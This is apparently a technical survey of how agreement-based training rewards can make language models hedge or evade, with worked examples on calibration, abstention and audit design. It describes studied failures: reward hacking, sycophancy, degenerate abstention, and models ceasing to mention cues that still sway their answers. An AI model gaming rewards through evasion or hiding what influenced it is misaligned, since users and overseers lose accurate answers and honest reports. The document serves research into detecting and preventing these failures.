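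A score based on the model's confidence could also favour evasion, because a stock phrase such as "it is hard to say" may be easier to predict, token by token, than an unfamiliar date. Developers can check this before training by sampling replies, labelling the evasive ones and seeing whether they are more common among replies with higher scores.

For the flaws that Africa and Mani did test, the rate of misbehaviour in most cases differed by less than ten points between low-scoring and high-scoring replies. Drawing a single sample often reduced reward hacking as much as choosing among several. They speculate that choosing among many samples may favour "generic or uninformative outputs", but they did not measure this.

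### Fine-tuning without selection

Because choosing among answers seemed to hardly matter, Africa and Mani tested training without any selection. They had four of the flawed models write one answer to each prompt, always taking the most probable next token, and fine-tuned them on those answers with no scoring or filtering. They ran this 20 times for each flaw. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs, by 7.1 points on average, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, by 0.8 points. Three of the five answer-generating methods reduced reward hacking by less than 3 points. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from training a model on its own output, whether or not that output agrees with anything.

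Sycophancy, by contrast, fell by 0.7 points in training without selection but rose by 4.2 to 7.8 points under four of the five answer-generating methods. This suggests that selecting or revising answers increases sycophancy, but the evidence is weak. In direct comparisons, only one method was significantly worse than training without selection, and most of the methods also sampled more randomly, which could explain some of the difference. Sycophancy also rose in 18 of 20 runs, by an average of 1.5 points, when a separate reward model chose the answers, so the effect is not specific to self-agreement.

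Gupta and colleagues ran a similar check on bias-augmented training by removing the cue from the training prompts and keeping everything else. On Gemma, training without the cue still produced two thirds of the usual reduction in following that cue. On Llama, it made the model follow cues more often, so the effect of training on a model's own answers depends on the model.

Attributing hedging to an agreement reward requires a comparison with a model fine-tuned on its own unselected answers. Suppose a model hedges on 10% of questions before agreement training and 25% afterwards. If fine-tuning on unselected answers raises the rate to 22%, agreement accounts for only 3 of the 15 points. Such a rise without an agreement reward is quite plausible when a hedge is already the model's most probable reply. Always taking the most probable token will usually produce that hedge, and training on it will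 make it more common.

### Matching how often a behaviour occurs

Bias-augmented training teaches a model to copy the whole clean answer, which doesn't mention the cue. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) worried that a model would therefore learn to stop mentioning a cue that still influenced it. Their method, rate matching consistency training, compares only how often a chosen behaviour occurs with and without the cue.

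Suppose a model picks the user's suggested answer in 40% of samples with the cue and 5% without it. Let $p$ be the first rate and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the second, and let $T$ be 1 if a reply picks the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. Each reply to the prompt with the cue gets the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p)$$

A reply with the suggested answer scores −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other reply scores +0.14. GRPO then makes the suggested answer less common until the two rates match.

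Imran and colleagues trained two models on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer, and tested them on five others. On Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching reduced the influence of the new cues as much as bias-augmented training did, and on gpt-oss-20b it reduced their influence more. In replies where a cue had changed the answer, bias-augmented training made the models mention the cue much less often. A control that trained on pairs of identical clean prompts did not have this effect, so the consistency objective was responsible. Rate matching caused no significant drop in mentions of any of the new cues, although gpt-oss-20b did mention the cue from training less often.

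Rate matching preserves this openness by leaving the rest of the reply free, but this also removes the protection against hedging. "It is hard to say" doesn't pick the suggested answer, so it gets a reward of +0.14, the same as the correct answer. Imran and colleagues did use a KL penalty, and accuracy without the cue stayed about the same. However, their test questions were so hard that no model got more than about a quarter right, and the reward applies only to prompts with the cue, where new hedging would be most likely to appear.

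Gupta and colleagues found a different side effect. After rate matching, their Gemma model answered "D" to 54% of multiple-choice questions that had no cue. A model that often answers D will seem to resist any cue that points to another letter. The researchers therefore counted again, treating every wrong answer as following the cue and leaving out questions where the model's most frequent answer was correct. By this count, for cues placed just after the answer options, rate matching removed only 18% of cue following, compared with 36% for bias-augmented training. Unlike Imran and colleagues, they had asked for a letter with no reasoning, which may have made it easier for the model to learn to default to D. The model partially collapsed onto one letter, but its answers were still specific.

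### Matching tone on opposing political subjects

Hedging is an easier way to earn reward when the reward compares tone. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to treat paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, alike. Their judge compares each reply with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gives the highest score to a reply midway between them. A reply that presents both sides without taking a position can easily get that score.

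Phan and colleagues state that rewarding balance alone pushes a model to hedge, refuse or present both sides instead of answering. They therefore also rewarded helpfulness. On their own tests, Qwen3-14B's score for consistent tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpful answers from 51.6% to 95.1%. Those gains come from the combined training, so they don't show how much hedging a reward for balance alone would have caused.

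## Testing whether a trained model has become evasive

Few of the training studies recorded how often their models avoided answering before and after training, so their data can't show whether training for agreement made the models evasive. A developer can find out for a particular model with a planned comparison, and most of the work comes before training starts.

### Choosing the questions

Hedging is a fault when the model can answer the question, correct when the question has no answer, and may be either when the question is contested. The test therefore needs three separate sets of questions, one for each case, with no questions that were used in training.

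The developer can build the answerable set by telling the starting model always to give an answer, sampling it twenty times per question, and keeping the questions it gets right at least nineteen times. The developer should then measure the baseline on new samples, because some questions will have passed by luck and reusing the original samples would make the starting model look better than it is.

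The questions are also worth checking, because a model may decline to answer one that doesn't make sense. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, models declined to answer only 12 of the prompts that supposedly contained all the necessary information. Most of those 12 referred to multiple-choice options that the prompt didn't show.

The same study suggests a way to make unanswerable questions. Removing the key name from an answerable question leaves one on the same subject that the model should question instead of answering. But the models answered 31.8% of these shortened questions correctly, probably because some still contained strong clues. Developers should discard any that a person could answer.

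For contested questions, *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) used 200 moral dilemmas from the most ambiguous part of an existing benchmark. A judge model asked each model critical questions about its argument, and two judges scored the answers rather than the verdicts. The study scored stability of position separately, because changing one's mind can be a reasonable response to a good objection. This approach suits a test for evasion because a model that replies "both sides have a point" then has to explain what the points are.

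### Recording the starting model

The developer should save the starting model's ordinary replies and its answers when the prompt forbids abstaining. It also helps to record the confidence level below which the model stops answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a curve to 1,000 of Gemma 27B's decisions to answer or abstain and found that the model stopped answering when its confidence fell below about 39%. If training raised that threshold to 60% and left forced answers as accurate as before, the model would have become more cautious without losing knowledge.

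Every version of the model must get the same prompts, because wording can affect abstention more than training does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked 12 versions of small open models short factual questions, with a scoring rule that favored answering only if they were more than 75% likely to be right. On average, they abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line, one model abstained on 483 of 500 questions, although it answered 32% of those correctly when told never to abstain.

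The wording of a prompt can also hide evasion. Moon trained a model to abstain when it was likely to be wrong, and under the 75% rule it answered 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 90%. A developer who tested that model only with requests for short answers would have missed nearly all of its abstentions, so the test should include prompts without format instructions.

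### Training matched versions

The developer then trains four versions of the starting model on the same prompts for the same number of steps. One gets a reward for agreement only, one for accuracy only, and one for both. The fourth trains on the model's own unselected outputs, which by themselves can change how a model behaves. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Hedges on answerable questions |
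|---|---|
| Starting model | 3% |
| Own unselected outputs | 5% |
| Agreement only | 16% |
| Accuracy only | 2% |
| Agreement and accuracy | 4% |

Here the agreement reward increases hedging by 11 points more than training on unselected outputs would have. Combining it with the accuracy reward removes the whole increase.

Fine-tuning on unselected outputs is an imperfect control for agreement training with GRPO, because the two methods update the model differently. A closer control would use GRPO but randomly shuffle the agreement rewards within each group of answers. This would preserve the spread of rewards within each group but remove their connection to agreement.

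Small test sets can miss a real change. If hedging rises from 5% to 10% on 100 questions, the rise is about 1.4 times its standard error, and chance could well explain it. On 500 questions, it is about three times the standard error. Each version also needs several training runs, because one run could differ from another by luck.

### What to measure

None of the following measures is enough on its own.

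| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge rate, split by correctness | Share of replies that hedge, counted separately for questions the model gets right and wrong when forced to answer | Depends on the method of spotting hedges |
| Coverage | Share of questions the model answers | Counts vague answers |
| Specificity | How many possibilities an answer rules out | Favours false precision |
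| Forced accuracy | Share of answers that are right when the prompt forbids abstaining | Includes lucky guesses |
| Calibration error | Average gap between stated confidence and accuracy | Can be zero for an uninformative model |
| Variety | How much answers differ across samples and across questions | Also falls when a model drops wrong answers |
| Length | Words per reply | Short replies can be specific |

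The first measure relies on forced answers. A reply of "it is hard to say" is neither right nor wrong, but forcing the model to answer the same question shows whether it could have answered correctly. If hedging rises mainly on questions where the forced answer is wrong, the model has become more careful. If hedging rises equally whether the forced answer is right or wrong, users can't use the hedges to judge which answers to doubt.

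To compute calibration error, the developer sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "I'm 60% sure" to every answer has an error of zero, even though it expresses equal confidence in its right and wrong answers.

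Goren and colleagues measure specificity by counting how many people or things a claim could describe. This works for facts such as dates and places but is harder to apply to explanations. One possibility is to show a judge a reply and ten questions about the same subject, and ask which question the reply answers. "Engineers found rust in the main cables" fits a question about why a bridge closed but not one about who designed it, whereas "several factors played a part" would fit most of the ten. If the judge picks the right question less often after training, the replies have become more generic. Nobody seems to have tried this on a model trained for agreement, so the developer should first check that the test separates good and generic replies written by people.

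### Why agreement and accuracy can both mislead

A model that gives the same evasive reply every time is perfectly consistent, and Con-RAG's collapse signature would probably not reveal the evasion. Accuracy seems to be a safer measure, but its reliability depends on how the test scores a reply that makes no claim.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the 817-question test of common misconceptions on which Chen and colleagues later measured informativeness. It counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would have been perfectly truthful. Lin and colleagues therefore scored informativeness as well. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A human participant was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

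Researchers still use the two scores, sometimes in a way that weakens the protection. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) multiplies the truthful share by the informative share and treats the product as the share of replies that are both. This is correct only if truthfulness and informativeness are unrelated. All of GPT-3's false answers were informative, so 63% of its answers were informative overall. The product is about 37%, well above the actual figure of 21%. Counting the replies that pass both tests avoids the error.

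The informativeness score is also lenient, because an answer passes if it is potentially relevant to the question, however little detail it gives.

Leaving abstentions out of the accuracy figure causes a similar problem. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called HAUNT. Five models wrote true and false statements about films and novels, then judged their own and one another's statements. A model could reply "true", "false" or "I don't know", but the main results ignored the "I don't know" replies. Dutta and colleagues warn that an extremely cautious model could therefore appear to win by answering only when it was sure.

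They recalculated the scores with "I don't know" replies included and report that the order of the models stayed the same. That is true for films, but for novels their figures show GPT-5 dropping from third of five to last when those replies are included. Most of the other models' scores are identical in both sets of figures, so the second set may be incomplete, and it isn't clear how far GPT-5 fell.

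Accuracy over all questions has the opposite bias, because it rewards guessing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A developer using one of those nine would score a justified hedge as a failure. Reporting right, wrong and hedged replies separately is better than choosing between the two accuracy figures.

### Weaknesses of word lists

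The simplest way to count hedges is to search for phrases such as "I don't know" or "it depends". Moon tried a program that looked for abstention phrases in the first sentence of a reply, and compared it with a language model that read the whole reply. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the program matched labels based on human review 83.8% of the time, and the language model matched them 97.1% of the time. For three of the four model families, almost none of the abstentions appeared as a set phrase in the first sentence, so the program would have counted almost no abstentions for those models.

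Word lists also fail to separate tone from substance. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, studied replies to people who had behaved badly, and had a model rewrite the replies to sound more receptive to the other person's view. Hedging is one of the features that make a reply sound receptive. The rewrites scored much higher for receptiveness, but 97.9% of them kept the original verdict. For example, "I can see why you were upset, though I think you were wrong" is gentler than "you were wrong" but gives the same answer. An audit should therefore record a reply's conclusion separately from its wording.

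The researchers also compared two ways of scoring receptiveness against human ratings. The correlation with those ratings was 0.48 for a language model and 0.34 for a package that counts words. Neither method is accurate enough to judge individual replies.

Word counts can be informative if they separate different kinds of hedge. Henselmans and colleagues counted words of possibility, expressions of personal doubt, contrasting words, and words that limit how often or how widely a claim applies. They found that weak defences of a position were associated with hedging about what is true, but not with length. Limiting words can make a claim more precise, as when "bridges rust" becomes "steel bridges often rust near the sea". A developer who added up all four counts could therefore mistake precision for evasion.

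### Weaknesses of automated judges

The judge prompts in *Jagged Judges* are a useful starting point. The hedging prompt defines hedging as opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats, and asks for a score from 1 (a clear, direct argument) to 5 (so qualified that no position is visible). It tells the judge to ignore the conversation before the reply, so the judge can't consider whether a hedge was justified or whether the reply answered the question. An evasive reply with no hedges, such as "it opened once construction was complete", would probably get a 1.

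The refusal prompt partly fills this gap. Its scale runs from doing exactly what the user asked to declining without offering anything else, and caveats don't affect the score. A reply that sidesteps the question should score poorly even if it contains no hedge, provided the judge detects the evasion.

The paper also tests how stable the verdicts are. Nine models judged the same 100 replies to political prompts, and the researchers then repeated the request or argued with the judge for up to ten turns. The table shows how often verdicts changed. On the five-point scales, only a move of at least two points counts as a change.

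| Test | Hedging, yes or no | Hedging, 1–5 | Refusal, yes or no | Refusal, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same request repeated | 0.1% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| "Are you sure?" | 11.9% | 12.9% | 26.9% | 27.3% |
| Three invented reviewers disagree | 54.0% | 31.6% | 69.2% | 50.2% |

When the hedging verdicts did change under pressure, the direction depended on the scale. On the yes-or-no scale, 87.5% of the changes were towards "hedged", but on the five-point scale only 27.8% were towards more hedging. The researchers suggest this is partly because a score can fall gradually, while a yes-or-no verdict has to flip. Whatever the cause, a developer should use the same scale before and after training.

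The first row matters most in practice because nobody argues with the judge in an ordinary audit. For hedging, it shows only that the judges are consistent. Their verdicts could still be wrong, since a judge can make the same mistake every time and these replies have no correct labels to check against.

Checking the judge therefore requires people to label a few hundred replies, using clear definitions and without knowing which version of the model wrote each one. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, two raters at first agreed only moderately on how much uncertainty each answer expressed (0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). After rereading the definitions and scoring again, they agreed completely. If time is short, the raters should start with replies on which several automated judges disagree. In *Jagged Judges*, such disagreement predicted which verdicts would change under pressure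 better than repeating the request to one judge did.

### Paired political prompts

On political questions, a model can treat both sides equally by refusing to help either. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that guards against this, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the replies on three separate measures. To count as even-handed, both replies must be helpful, with similar depth and evidence. The other two measures are the share of replies that acknowledge opposing perspectives and the share that refuse.

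| Model | Even-handed | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 were about equally even-handed, but Opus included opposing perspectives considerably more often. Whether that counts as needless hedging depends on the request. Counterarguments are necessary when a user asks for the evidence for and against a policy, but may be unwanted in a persuasive essay. A developer who uses this test to look for evasion should therefore report the rate of opposing perspectives separately for each type of request.

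The choice of grader matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply only acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, while Claude marked such pairs down. Those replies are the most important ones to catch when testing for evasion, and graders can disagree about them even when they agree on most pairs.

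### An audit of 1,000 questions

In a hypothetical test, a developer asks a model 1,000 factual questions before and after agreement training, and counts a reply as hedged if it doesn't commit to an answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 550 | 450 |
| Wrong | 350 | 150 |
| Hedged | 100 | 400 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 61% | 75% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 55% | 45% |

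The model looks much better by one accuracy figure and much worse by the other. To find out which is closer to the truth, the developer has to look at the 300 newly hedged questions. Suppose the starting model got 100 of them right and 200 wrong, and no other question changed category. If the model had chosen 300 of its 900 attempted questions at random, it would have lost about

$$300 \times \frac{550}{900} \approx 183$$

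right answers. It lost only 100, so its hedging was selective.

Selective hedging can still lower a model's total score. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $c$ points and a hedge scores 0, training changed the total by $200c - 100$, which is positive only if $c$ is more than 0.5. The trained model is therefore worse for a pub quiz, where a wrong answer usually loses nothing, but probably better for questions about drug doses.

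The break-even point matches a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. Under this rule, a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold $t$, and the penalty for a wrong answer is $t/(1-t)$. A penalty of 0.5 corresponds to a threshold of one third, which is also the share of the 300 questions that the starting model got right. Random hedging would have improved the score only at a threshold above 61%.

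The totals alone can't show that the hedging was selective. Suppose the model had hedged at random on 300 questions it had attempted before training, losing 183 right answers and 117 wrong ones, and training had also corrected 83 of the remaining wrong answers. The totals would still be 450 right, 150 wrong and 400 hedged. The developer therefore needs to save each question's outcome before and after training.

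Not all of the 100 lost right answers are evasions, either, since some may have been lucky guesses. The developer should check how often the starting model answered each question correctly across twenty samples, then force the trained model to answer the same questions. If the starting model was right nineteen times out of twenty and the trained model still gives the right answer when forced, it is evading a question it can answer. If its forced answer is wrong instead, training has damaged its knowledge, which is a different problem from evasion. If the starting model was right only six times out of twenty, the new hedge is probably justified.

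Moon uses a measure called selection regret to test whether a model could have chosen better questions to abstain on. In this example, the developer could rank the 900 attempted questions by the starting model's vote share and count the right answers among the lowest 300. If there are 60, the trained model gave up 40 more right answers than this rule would have, a regret of 40/300, or 0.13. Moon compared models' abstentions with their own estimates of whether each answer was correct and found an average regret of 0.07, but the result varied widely between models and changed with the grading method. A developer should therefore calculate regret with at least two graders before relying on it.

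## Adding terms that keep answers specific and calibrated

If an agreement reward makes a model evasive, a developer can drop the reward or add an *anchor*, a term in the training objective that ties answers to something other than agreement. The table compares four kinds of anchor.

| Anchor | What it prevents | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on some questions | Evasion and popular wrong answers on those questions | Someone has to supply the labels, and simple grading encourages guessing |
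| KL penalty | Large changes from the starting model | Keeps the starting model's hedges |
| Reward for informative content | Answers that rule out very little | Pays as much for a made-up detail as for a true one |
| Dropping questions with divided votes | Training on the least reliable pseudo-labels | Keeps questions on which the model agrees on a hedge or a wrong answer |

Correct labels are the most direct way to tie the reward to accuracy. "It is hard to say" never matches the correct year, so it gets no reward on a labelled question, however often the model repeats it. A modest number of labels may be enough to discourage evasion, because the same evasive reply fits nearly every question, but they would do less to correct popular wrong answers to unlabelled questions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes a method that needs correct labels for only some questions. It uses majority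 votes for others, giving less weight to votes that seem less reliable, and discards the rest.

Dropping questions with divided votes needs no labels, but it keeps a question if the model hedges in eighteen of twenty samples, so training would reinforce the hedge. *AQA-TTRL* (2025), a method for questions about audio, keeps every question and multiplies each question's update by $e^{\text{vote share}}$. A unanimous question then counts about twice as much as one with a vote share of 0.3. This is gentler than dropping questions, but a unanimous hedge gets the maximum weight.

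A reward for informative answers has to be large to outweigh the reward for agreement. Suppose a developer uses the measure of Goren and colleagues to score how far an answer narrows down a century, so that a year scores 1, a decade 0.5 and the whole century 0. The model that spread its answers over 1867, 1868, 1869 and 1871 had an agreement of 0.30 when it wrote years and 0.82 when it wrote decades. If the total reward is agreement plus $\gamma$ times information, years earn $0.30 + \gamma$ and decades earn $0.82 + 0.5\gamma$, so years earn more only if $\gamma$ is above 1.04. But a reward that large also teaches the model to name a year when it doesn't know the answer, since a made-up year scores as high for information as the right one. Rewarding information only when the answer is correct would solve this, but it requires labels.

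### A KL penalty preserves hedges along with detail

With a KL penalty, two replies that earn the same reward keep the relative probability they had before training, so a model that hedged 40% of the time will keep doing so unless hedges and specific answers earn different rewards.

The penalty may not prevent new hedging either. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show that a model can stop answering altogether and incur only a limited penalty. If the starting model abstains with probability $h$, the penalty for always abstaining is $\beta \log(1/h)$, and the same formula applies to any other reply. With Con-RAG's weight of 0.05, a model that hedged 10% of the time could hedge every time with a penalty of about 0.12, while its agreement might rise by much more than that.

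The penalty favours whichever reply was more common to begin with. If the same model had started out answering "1867" 36% of the time, always giving that answer would incur a penalty of only 0.05 and produce the same agreement. So a KL penalty is a reasonable anchor only if the model was already specific.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Correct labels cause a different problem if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best choice, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. Adding labels scored this way to an agreement reward would discourage justified hedges as much as evasion.

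Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining the better choice when a model is unsure. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, and an abstention scores 0, a model that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of $p - \lambda(1-p)$ from answering. This is positive only if $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where the model would need to be about 99% sure to answer.

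Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the prompt, which would let a developer check a model's behaviour by comparing its error rates at different thresholds. If the prompt omits the threshold, the model has to infer how much an error matters.

### When credit for abstaining goes too far

*TruthRL* (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This preserved some abstention, whereas rewarding only right or wrong had quickly driven it almost to zero. *TIAR* (2026) points out that these rewards fix the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, and proposes giving more credit for abstaining on questions where most attempts fail.

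But the same three rewards can make a model abstain far too often. *KARL* (2026) reports a run in which abstention rose rapidly while accuracy fell. The cause seems to be groups of samples with no right answer. Suppose six of eight samples are wrong and two say "I don't know". GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, so the model learns to abstain. Once all eight samples abstain, learning on that question stops.

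Che and colleagues studied how abstaining can spread to questions that the model could answer. When a model rarely answers, few samples contain an answer, so the reward has little effect on its decision to answer. They prove that the effect of the KL penalty fades at the same rate. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the model appears to be improving. In their experiments, models stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions that they could still solve. The proof assumes that answering everything would lose points on average and that all questions share a simple mechanism for deciding whether to answer. It doesn't cover ordinary language models in general, so the experiments are better evidence that the problem is real.

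GRPO can also cancel the effect of the chosen penalty because it divides rewards by their spread. If seven of eight samples abstain and one is wrong, the wrong answer gets a normalized reward of −2.65, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. If the one answer is right, it gets +2.65. Training therefore favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer intended a threshold of 90%.

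In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) left out that division when they tested abstention on school mathematics. Their small Qwen model was right on 70% of the problems it answered. The reward was $r$ for a right answer and $b$ for "I don't know", so answering had the higher average reward when $0.7r > b$. Whenever this held, the model still answered more than 20% of the problems. When the reward for abstaining was high enough, every run ended with the model answering 20% or fewer. A model that abstained selectively would probably have answered more, since a model that averages 70% on school problems usually solves many of them nearly every time.

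### Rewards for stated confidence

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model always answers and states its confidence, and the developer withholds answers below a chosen threshold when the model is in use. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models to do the first part. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

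$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

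Suppose "1932" has a 60% chance of being right and "1931" has a 30% chance. Answering "1932" with 60% confidence gets an average reward of 0.36. Claiming certainty in "1932" lowers the average to 0.20, and switching to "1931" with 30% confidence lowers it to 0.09. "It is hard to say" gets at most 0, because it is never correct. The confidence term in contrast-consistent search also ruled out a noncommittal answer, but unlike this reward, it penalised justified doubt.

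The protection against vagueness depends on the grader. If the grader accepts "the early 1930s", that answer is almost certain to be right and earns a reward of almost 1, far more than an uncertain "1932". Damani and colleagues avoided this problem on factual questions by requiring an exact match during training.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score, another common measure, would bring back a version of this problem. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

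Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from most training questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They used no KL penalty.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
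| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model's confidence also helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69, while the model trained on correctness alone scored 0.50, no better than chance. Results were similar in mathematics, where calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.7%. On unfamiliar tests, though, the calibration error was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers.

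Another limitation is that the model learns only from the confidence levels it happens to sample, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes. If it writes "95%" nearly every time, training has few statements of doubt to reinforce. The theory of Che and colleagues treats confidence as a number that training can adjust smoothly, so it may overstate how well training works for models that write their confidence as text.

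### Vote share as a target for confidence

Damani's reward requires known correct answers. Without them, a developer can use the vote share to estimate how confident the model should be. If a model answers "1932" in twelve of twenty samples, it learns to say that it is 60% sure, but it is not rewarded for answering "1932" more often.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found that two samples per question can be enough to calibrate a model's confidence. They trained a small predictor to estimate, from the model's internal activations, whether a second answer would match the first. One match is weak evidence about a single question, but over many questions the predictor learns what share of samples typically agree with each kind of answer. They then used a separate set of matches to correct its estimates.

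Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the two-sample predictor's average calibration error was 0.083, compared with 0.268 for the models' own stated confidence. Vote shares from 100 samples had an error of 0.090, and a predictor trained on correct labels had 0.051. The two-sample predictor was worse than the 100-sample vote at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.685 against 0.836. This method doesn't change the answering model, so it can't make the model's answers vaguer.

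Training the model to state the vote share as its confidence takes more care. Suppose the reward is $-(q-m)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $m$ is 1 if another sample matches the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The model does best by stating the vote share $s$, which leaves an average penalty of $s(1-s)$. That penalty is 0.24 at a vote share of 0.6 but only about 0.05 at 0.95, so the model can also gain by making its answers more uniform, and the confidence reward then rewards agreement. A developer can prevent this by taking the answers and vote shares from a frozen copy of the model and training only the statement of confidence.

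*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows why such training must include questions that the model gets wrong. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each question from Gemma 3 4B, counted how many were correct, and fine-tuned the model to state a matching confidence. Unlike a pure vote share, these targets depend on knowing the correct answers. The original plan kept only questions on which the most common answer was correct. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, and the trained model's confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.51). When Cacioli put the other questions back, the AUROC rose to 0.77.

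The second result came from an unplanned follow-up on one small model, whose accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, perhaps because it was now also learning from wrong answers. The model also almost always gave its confidence as either "5%" or "95%", and those answers were right 22% and 77% of the time. Still, the comparison suggests that a developer who drops divided questions from agreement training should keep them for confidence training.

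Vote share is a bad target when the model is consistently wrong. A model that gives the wrong date, "1934", in seventeen of twenty samples would learn to say it is 85% sure of that date. Larger models may not solve this. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found that errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, while errors repeated every time stayed about as common or increased slightly.

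However, different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong. Tan and colleagues used a second model's activations to help detect repeated errors, which raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. Their detector needed correct labels for training, but the small overlap in errors suggests that agreement with a different model could be a useful check when labels are scarce.

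### KnowRL rewards agreement about ability

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, applied an agreement reward to a model's judgments of what it can do. The model proposes a task that it considers feasible or infeasible, then judges the task $k = 8$ times. The reward is the share of judgments $y_i$ that match the majority:

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[y_i = \text{Maj}\{y_1,\dots,y_k\}\big]$$

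A model that always answered "feasible" would get the maximum reward of 1, as would one that always answered "infeasible". The second model would be evasive, since it would disclaim tasks it could do. A model could also score well by proposing only easy tasks, because it would judge them the same way every time. Kale and Dhami saw something similar when their models began to propose tasks that were too simple or too complex. In response, they filtered out repetitive tasks, badly formed ones, and those with giveaway words such as "video". These filters restrict which tasks the model can propose, but they don't stop it from judging every task the same way.

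After 30 rounds, both models had improved on two tests. In one, each model proposed feasible and infeasible tasks and then checked its own classification. In the other, each model sorted 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions from an existing dataset.

| Model | Own tasks, accuracy | Existing questions, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.6% → 43.0% | 56.1% → 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% → 48.3% | 62.2% → 68.3% |

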